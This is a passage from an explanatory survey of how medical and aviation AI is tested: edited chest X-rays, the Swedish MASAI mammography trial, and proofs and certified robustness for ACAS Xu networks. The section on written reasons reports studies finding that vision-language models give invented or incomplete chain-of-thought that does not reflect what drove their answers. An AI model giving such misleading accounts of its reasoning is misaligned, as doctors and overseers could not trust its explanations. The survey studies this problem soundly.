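Swapping a side marker by hand is laborious and tests one suspicion at a time. Image generators make such experiments much easier. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that redraws a real chest X-ray to include a finding described in a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", while leaving the rest of the anatomy alone. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings tried, the requested abnormality appeared in 89% to 99% of cases, and the researchers dropped the other two.

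They then took X-rays with no abnormality, added one finding and recorded how four existing classifiers changed their scores for the other findings. A classifier that responds to each disease separately should barely change those scores, but all four changed them substantially. Adding an unrelated finding could raise the pneumonia or lung fluid scores of ElixrB, a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. A plausible explanation is that these models partly detect whether a patient is generally sick and raise every score accordingly.

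The editing program has also learned shortcuts. When asked to add fluid in the lungs, it also drew an enlarged heart in 92% of images, and for the other findings it did so in 35% to 50%. So when a classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the classifier may be right. The enlarged hearts can't easily explain why adding fluid raised scores for hernia. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the program may leave traces that no human reader can see but a classifier might respond to. An edit that changed nothing visible would be a useful control, like the random patches in the COVID-19 study.

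Edited images, unlike heat maps, can also serve as training data. The researchers trained a classifier on NIH images together with edited versions, and its AUC for fluid in the lungs rose from 0.766 to 0.901 on other NIH images. On images from a Spanish hospital it rose less, from 0.762 to 0.796, and the classifier improved on five of the six findings. Ark+, trained on far more data, still did better there, at 0.869. The new classifier also learned a mild shortcut in the opposite direction. Every edited image had exactly one added finding, so the classifier tended to underestimate the chance of a second.

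Editing an image is a better test than a heat map because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect, but it covers only the changes that someone thinks of making. Some tools therefore search more widely for traces of sex, age or race in the numbers that a network computes for an image before its final scores. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such detectors. Three reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none. On a large set of chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 detected traces of the patient's sex, or three to five of the ten left after removing the unreliable three. Even a correct detection shows only that the information is present in the network, as information about the hospital was present in Zech and colleagues' images. Finding out whether the diagnosis depends on the detected information requires an intervention.

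### Written reasons

Newer systems can produce written explanations. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces text, often including a chain of thought, which is a series of written steps before the answer. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, present one that writes out its reading of an X-ray step by step, and they offer this as the transparency that earlier models lacked. They first trained it on examples of written reasoning and then rewarded it for producing the correct list of abnormalities. A doctor can check this text more easily than a heat map, because each sentence makes a claim about the image. But the reward depends on the final list, so it does not directly reward the model for writing down the steps that produced the answer.

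Several groups have tested whether models' written descriptions match the image. *S-Chain* (2025) trained models on medical images in which experts had marked the relevant region. It found that models taught through text alone often named the right anatomy but made little use of the region's coordinates, and their reasoning was sometimes incomplete or invented. *CheXthought* (2026) tested models on 300 chest X-rays by withholding the image, blacking out the region that mattered for the diagnosis, or blurring the picture. If a model still describes a disease when the diseased area is hidden, the description must come from something other than that area. In one of these conditions, every model reported findings of disease in every case.

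Heat maps for these models can also miss the part of the X-ray that drove the answer. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) built a benchmark of cases in which interventions had identified that part. Four families of existing methods often failed to find it, including gradient-based methods and asking the model directly. The paper's own method intervenes by altering anatomical regions one at a time and measuring the effect on the answer.

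Researchers can also intervene on the words. They alter a step in the chain of thought, for example by changing "left lung" to "right lung", and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use that step to reach its answer. A changed answer is harder to interpret because, as *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out, language models tend to defer to text that someone puts in front of them. The model may adopt the altered step as it would adopt a confident remark from a user, and its answer would then change even if its own reasoning had never affected it. An experiment has to control for this deference before a changed answer can count as evidence that the written reasons are the real ones.

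## The Swedish trial of AI in mammography screening

A randomised trial can show how patients fare when doctors use an opaque system, even if nobody can explain the system's outputs. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The breast-screening evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, in which researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

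### How the trial worked

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. Once a woman's images were in the hospital's archive, the archive software assigned them to a group at random. In the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical) scored each examination from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level. The score had several effects:

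- One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologist saw only after a first look without them.
- For the riskiest 1%, the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, and radiologists made every decision. The sixteen radiologists who took part rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. They knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know which group they had been assigned to.

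The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's final scheduled screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In earlier studies, 20–30% of them had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Counting them is a good way to see what a screening programme misses.

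Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so any difference in outcomes must come from the reading procedure or from chance, and the researchers could calculate how much chance was likely to contribute. They did not need to know what the network responds to. If Transpara relied on a shortcut, as the pneumonia classifiers did, and gave low scores to real cancers, any that the single radiologist also missed would show up later as interval cancers.

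*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
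| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, with almost no increase in false alarms.

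### "Not worse" and "better"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one. This makes sense when the new procedure has another advantage, such as saving work. Researchers must decide in advance how much worse is acceptable. Lång and colleagues set this margin at 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.2 between the two rates. At the control group's rate, that would be about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women.

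The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the trial met its margin. The trial did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because that would require the whole confidence interval to be below 1.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 11. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), and a difference of 11 or more would occur about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

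Even for "not worse", MASAI only narrowly met its margin. The usual approximation for the 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) on the logarithm of the ratio, reproduces the published limits of 0.65 and 1.18. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 1.21 and the trial would have missed its margin. With 93 in both groups, the upper limit would have been 1.33. So MASAI succeeded only because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers than the control group. The result is still fairly strong evidence against serious harm. If AI-supported reading really caused 20% more interval cancers, a result this favourable would occur only about 2% of the time.

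Much of the publicity claimed more than this. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and Lund University promised "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), an outside radiologist treated the 12% as an established improvement. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, stating that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026). The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction nonsignificant.

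The reported 27% fall in aggressive types of interval cancer (43 cases against 59) could also be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues present it only as a description. A true 12% reduction in interval cancers overall may well exist, but a trial would need more than a million women, over ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Where the higher sensitivity comes from

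Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, out of all those found at screening or as interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers is not. The trial therefore showed higher sensitivity without showing fewer missed cancers.

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Even if the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised its sensitivity to 78.4%. The total number of cancers also differs between the groups by 65, although random assignment should have made the totals similar. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

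Two other explanations are possible. AI-supported reading may have found cancers early that the control group's radiologists would find at the next round, or it may have found some that would never have harmed anyone (overdiagnosis). The types of cancer found mostly suggest early detection. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, most of which were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. They also found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and carry a greater risk of overdiagnosis, but about half of that increase was high-grade. The next screening round could help distinguish the two explanations, since a group whose cancers were found early should have fewer left to find, but MASAI covered only one round. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were endpoints of the trial, so the effect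 on both is unknown.

### Relying on a tool that nobody can explain

Several philosophers argue that evidence of this kind can justify using a system whose workings nobody understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody fully understands why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were justified in prescribing both drugs because they had evidence that patients improved. London thinks medicine should likewise require careful validation of AI for a specific use, and should not insist on an explanation at the cost of accuracy.

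Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting good explanations. In the 1980s, many heart-attack survivors took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these predicted sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 researchers stopped part of a randomised trial early because more patients were dying on two of the drugs than on placebo.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma base the argument on reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Jongsma apply this view to algorithms and call it computational reliabilism. They list four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: verification and validation,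 robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. They add that transparency would not remove the need for trust, because a method that explains an algorithm also needs to be justified. The heat maps that looked the same for trained and random networks support this point.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) develops a long-standing objection to reliabilism, which is that any belief can be described as the product of many different processes. Suppose a radiologist in Malmö clears a mammogram that scored 3. The process could be "AI-supported mammography", "an experienced reader using Transpara 1.7.0" or "one person reading a low-scoring image of a very dense breast". These may differ in reliability, and MASAI measured an average for something close to the second. A hospital in another country that wants to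 buy a later version of Transpara needs to know the reliability of a different process.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard object that doctors may make better use of a less accurate model that they understand than of a more accurate one that they don't. MASAI largely answers this objection in its own setting because it measured how the radiologists and the software performed together. But it didn't compare Transpara with an interpretable system, so it can't show which would have been better.

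Andrew Smart and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that reliability alone does not morally justify deploying a model where the stakes are high. Durán and Jongsma partly agree, since they think a reliable output justifies a doctor in believing it but not yet in acting on it. MASAI's margin shows why, because no measurement can determine how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable in exchange for nearly halving the radiologists' reading.

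### One reading centre and one kind of machine

The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a mammography program's performance depends on the X-ray machine, the software version and the people who use it. Old aspirin trials still apply because a tablet made today contains the same molecule as one made a century ago.

The readers and equipment hardly varied in MASAI. The women attended four screening sites, but the same group of radiologists in Malmö read all the images, which came from a single model of GE machine. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. American radiologists interviewed in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026) said that mammograms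 in the United States normally have only one reader, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

The mammography machine can greatly affect an AI program's results. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Clarisse de Vries and colleagues tested another commercial program on three years of images from a British screening service. At the threshold set in advance, the program would have recalled 48% of women, while the service recalled 5%. When the service upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the program's recall rate roughly tripled, although the program had not changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software, and they could not have foreseen this problem from a reliable record at one hospital.

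The trial also provides no evidence about using AI to read mammograms without a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 archived examinations, which estimated that AI triage could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Replacing two readers with one can reduce reading by at most 50%, so a 70% reduction means no radiologist would look at many of the images.

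Having a radiologist involved does not guarantee an independent check on the AI. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer. In one colonoscopy study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI after they had got used to it. Because the study compared two periods, other changes might explain the drop. If radiologists' skills decline over several years of reading with AI, the Swedish trial, which enrolled women for 20 months, might have finished too early to detect it.

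Finally, an average result can't establish that any single mammogram was read correctly. According to Lång and colleagues, 87–90% of cancers detected at screening scored 10 in earlier studies of the same version. Roughly one in ten therefore scored lower, and under MASAI's rules a single radiologist would have read those mammograms, knowing that the program had rated them as lower risk. That radiologist can't learn from the trial which low-scoring image contains the cancer. Results for subgroups help a little. In women with extremely dense breasts, for example, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. But every trial has this limitation, including drug trials, and two radiologists working without AI can't guarantee that they have read a particular image correctly either.

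### When the software changes

MASAI's researchers began testing version 1.7.0 in 2021 and published the main result in 2026. Developers release new versions much faster than that. Hospitals would always be using software that was years out of date if every new version needed its own trial. But if no new version needed one, the evidence would soon apply to a product that nobody uses.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a plan for AI should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan,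 the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

These rules make sense, but they shift much of the burden of proof from trials to tests on stored images. Such tests can miss a change in how well the software and the radiologist complement each other. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and the old and new versions each give 900 of them a score of 10. The test would show no difference between the versions. The remaining 100 mammograms go to a single radiologist. If the old version's 100 were mostly easy to spot, the radiologist might find 80 of the cancers. If the new version's 100 are mostly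 faint, the radiologist might find only 40, and screening would miss 40 more cancers than before. Redundant software has the same weakness when its versions fail on the same inputs. The manufacturer would have to test radiologists with the new version to detect the problem before release, and hospitals would have to keep counting interval cancers to detect it afterwards.

### The EDITH trial in England

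A much larger trial began in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, at a cost of £10 million. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Chance will decide which of three procedures each centre uses on a given clinic day:

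- Two human experts read the images, as they do now.
- One human expert reads the images first, and AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- AI first rates the likelihood of cancer, and one or two experts read the images depending on the rating, much as in MASAI.

Disagreements about whether to recall a woman go to further human experts, and at least one expert looks at every image.

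EDITH should remedy some of MASAI's weaknesses. It was originally planned to test five AI products, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. Each centre will use one approved product, chosen at random, and a separate study will compare the products on stored images from different makes of mammography machine. The researchers will also examine results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. Each group will have about 220,000 women, four times as many as in MASAI, which should roughly halve the uncertainty about interval cancers.

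But the main outcomes are different. EDITH will first report how many cancers screening finds and how many women it recalls. The researchers regard one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. In MASAI the corresponding increases were about 1.4 and 1.5. EDITH could therefore succeed on detection before it is clear how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. That depends partly on the interval cancers and on what the next screening round finds, which the researchers will analyse only after every woman has had a second round or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment takes the planned three years, this analysis will begin in 2032 at the earliest. The researchers also plan to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout, which would have to cover whatever versions are in use by then.

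## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network and mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can rule out wrong answers for every input in a stated set, whereas the Swedish trial could not rule out a misreading of any particular mammogram. The proof requires a precise definition of a wrong answer. Engineers can give one for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds rather than images. ACAS Xu became the standard test case for proofs about neural networks, and researchers have since extended the methods to images.

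### From a lookup table to 45 networks

When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near, ACAS Xu outputs one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can keep its course. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The choice depends on seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

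The designers calculated the scores in advance. They divided the seven quantities into a grid of 120 million points and scored all five advisories at each point, producing a table of 600 million numbers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that this table takes up over 2 gigabytes, even after being thinned out from one 180 times larger. Certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version small enough to run on existing hardware, which meant less than about 120 megabytes.

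Julian and colleagues trained a neural network of only 2.4 megabytes to reproduce the table. Keeping the advisories in the right order was hard, because the best and second-best scores are often so close that a small error swaps them. With an ordinary loss function, the network matched the table on 72–74% of turn advisories. A loss function that penalised such swaps more heavily raised this to 90–94%. Despite the remaining mismatches, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in millions of simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between grid points.

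An engineer can list every entry in a table, but the network also produces scores for the infinitely many points between entries, which simulation can only sample. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the table by storing it as a graph of yes-or-no tests instead of a neural network.

To speed up the calculation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network has the other five quantities as inputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. Each hidden unit, called a ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is active if its total is positive and inactive otherwise.

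### Ten properties

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a program of the same name to check ten properties of these networks, which were an early prototype. For each property, the program searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

The third property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network does not output "clear of conflict". In these networks the advisory with the lowest score wins, so in symbols the property is:

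1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980, *v*(int) ≥ 960 ⟹ *y*(clear) > min(*y*(weak left), *y*(weak right), *y*(strong left), *y*(strong right))

Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* is the intruder's direction and *ψ* is its heading (both in radians, relative to the drone's own heading), each *v* is a speed in feet per second, and each *y* is a score.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
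|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
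| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

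The two refutations had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 was a real difference between the network and the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, so the specification needed correcting. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

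The proof of Property 3 shows that the network outputs some kind of turn, but not that it picks the better direction or that the turn prevents a collision. At the speeds the property covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions. The proof also assumes that the distance and angle are correct, so it does not cover sensor errors.

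### A proof for a network with two units

The method is easier to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂).

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never more than 2.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows for both units reaching 2 at once, which would require *x*₁ = 2.

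A better method encloses each unit between straight lines. When *z* lies between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line *z*/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two *x*₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic can't account for. In a larger network, a verifier carries such lines from layer to layer, a method called linear bound propagation.

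The bound of 3 is still too high, so the next step is to split the problem according to whether a unit is active:

- **First unit inactive.** It outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2, so *y* ≤ 2.
- **First unit active.** It outputs exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂, but the line for the second unit still only gives *y* ≤ 3. So we split again:
  - **Second unit also active.** Then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ ≤ 2.
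  - **Second unit inactive.** Then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 2.

This covers every input, so *y* ≤ 2 always holds. The bound can't be lower, because *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 gives exactly 2. This procedure, called branch and bound, calculates a quick-to-compute bound and splits into cases only where that bound is too loose. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, but the proof needed only three cases because one bound covered two combinations.

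### Why some proofs take so long

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex avoids checking almost all of them. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input while it searches. It fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit, treating its active and inactive cases separately, only after fixing it several times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest. Checking property 1 still took 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

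Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle of a type called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test one condition:

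1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

This equals 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the results for all *n* conditions, and the total reaches *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. But this result concerns the worst case, and a network trained to avoid collisions may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

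### The verification competitions

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. The same approach won again in 2026.

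Tools for verifying ACAS Xu have improved greatly. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks. Each task pairs a property with a network and has a limit of 116 seconds. The tools proved the property in 139 tasks and refuted it in 47. The table compares this result with three other benchmarks. For the image classifiers, each task is to prove or refute that small changes to the pixels of one image leave its label the same.

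| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input numbers | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that judges the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

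The CIFAR-100 result understates what the tools can do on typical images, because the benchmark's designers had removed images that a basic method could verify. Seven tools also solved all 62 tasks for networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how long aircraft parts will last. The company has studied this use of formal methods with the European aviation regulator.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that NP-completeness makes such proofs intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The CIFAR-100 networks are well beyond that size, so this can't be a general limit. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The second row of the table includes some very large networks, but only five numbers vary. The difficulty comes from the number of units that could be either active or inactive within the stated range of inputs, which depends on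 the training and the width of the range as well as on the network's size.

The competition's networks are still much simpler than the ones in use. Its vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears at full size, but some of its tasks vary only a single pixel. The simplified object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or about 8,100 numbers, whereas a frame from a car's camera has 2.8 million.

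### Adversarial examples and certified robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives a different answer. Attack programs find such inputs by following the gradient of the score. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist.

Certified robustness is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of an image. A network is robust at an image *x* within distance *ε* if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel numbers each differ from those of *x* by at most *ε*. Pixel numbers usually run from 0 to 255, so a distance of 2/255 allows each number to move up or down by at most two steps. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so up to 5³⁰⁷² images lie within that distance, a count with over 2,000 digits. That is too many to test, but bounds on the network's outputs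 can cover them all.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify, using CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of tiny photographs, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories of slightly larger ones.

| Images and allowed change | Correct | Correct and certified | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
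| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network in the second row protects against changes of eight steps but misclassifies over 40% of unaltered images, a tradeoff that is hard to justify unless attacks are the main danger.

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for much larger networks by changing how the classifier works. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label comes up with probability *p*, which must be above one half, then no change smaller than

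*R* = *σ* × *z*(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. The method measures a change differently: square the change to each pixel number, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.9. Then *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *R* is 0.32. A change of that size could move a single value by about a third of the range from black to white. Spread evenly, it would move each value by about 1.5 steps out of 255 in a CIFAR image, and by only a fifth of a step in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

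Because *p* must be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. The 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests applies here too. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and *R* is at least 0.69. Unlike miles on the road, these trials are independent, because a computer draws the noise.

Levy and Perl would accept a statistical estimate instead of a proof. They recommend RoMA, a tool that estimates how often small random changes to an input alter the label. It samples altered inputs, fits a normal distribution to the highest score that any wrong label receives, and calculates the chance that this score crosses a threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. RoMA could be a useful measure of resistance to ordinary noise.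 It provides much weaker evidence for failure rates like one in a billion, which depend on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are no samples. It also does not cover an attacker who searches for the rare change that works.

### Fog, viewpoints and wrong labels

A robustness certificate covers only a tiny neighbourhood around one image, and most real-world changes fall outside it even when they are slight. Fog, for example, mixes the light from an object with grey. If a dark coat has a brightness of 50, the fog has a brightness of 200, and a tenth of the light comes from the fog, the coat's pixels rise to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 65. This very light fog changes the pixels by 15 steps, but the widest certificate in the table above covers changes of only up to eight.

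A new viewpoint is even harder to cover, because shifting the picture by one pixel can make a number at the edge of the coat jump from 50 to 200. The competition has a benchmark for camera movement, MetaRoom, but its proofs cover only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees.

The certificate also doesn't establish that the label is right, since a network that labels every image "road" would be certified too. The "correct and certified" column avoids this problem because people have labelled the test images, but the next frame from a car's camera has no label to check against. A classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as a marker in the corner of a chest X-ray, can also be certifiably robust, because changing every pixel by two steps leaves the marker visible.

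Researchers can describe larger changes by using a second network to generate the images. One benchmark does this for handwritten digits that lean to one side. The proof then covers every image the generator produces from a range of settings, but these images may differ from what a real camera would record. Proofs about how a camera-driven aircraft moves over time also rely on a generator in place of the real camera.

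### Explanations that carry a proof

Verifiers can also produce explanations with a guarantee that heat maps lack. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines such an explanation as a set of pixels that, if their values are kept, guarantee the label stays the same however the other pixels change within a distance *ε*. The explanation is minimal if removing any pixel from the set would break the guarantee.

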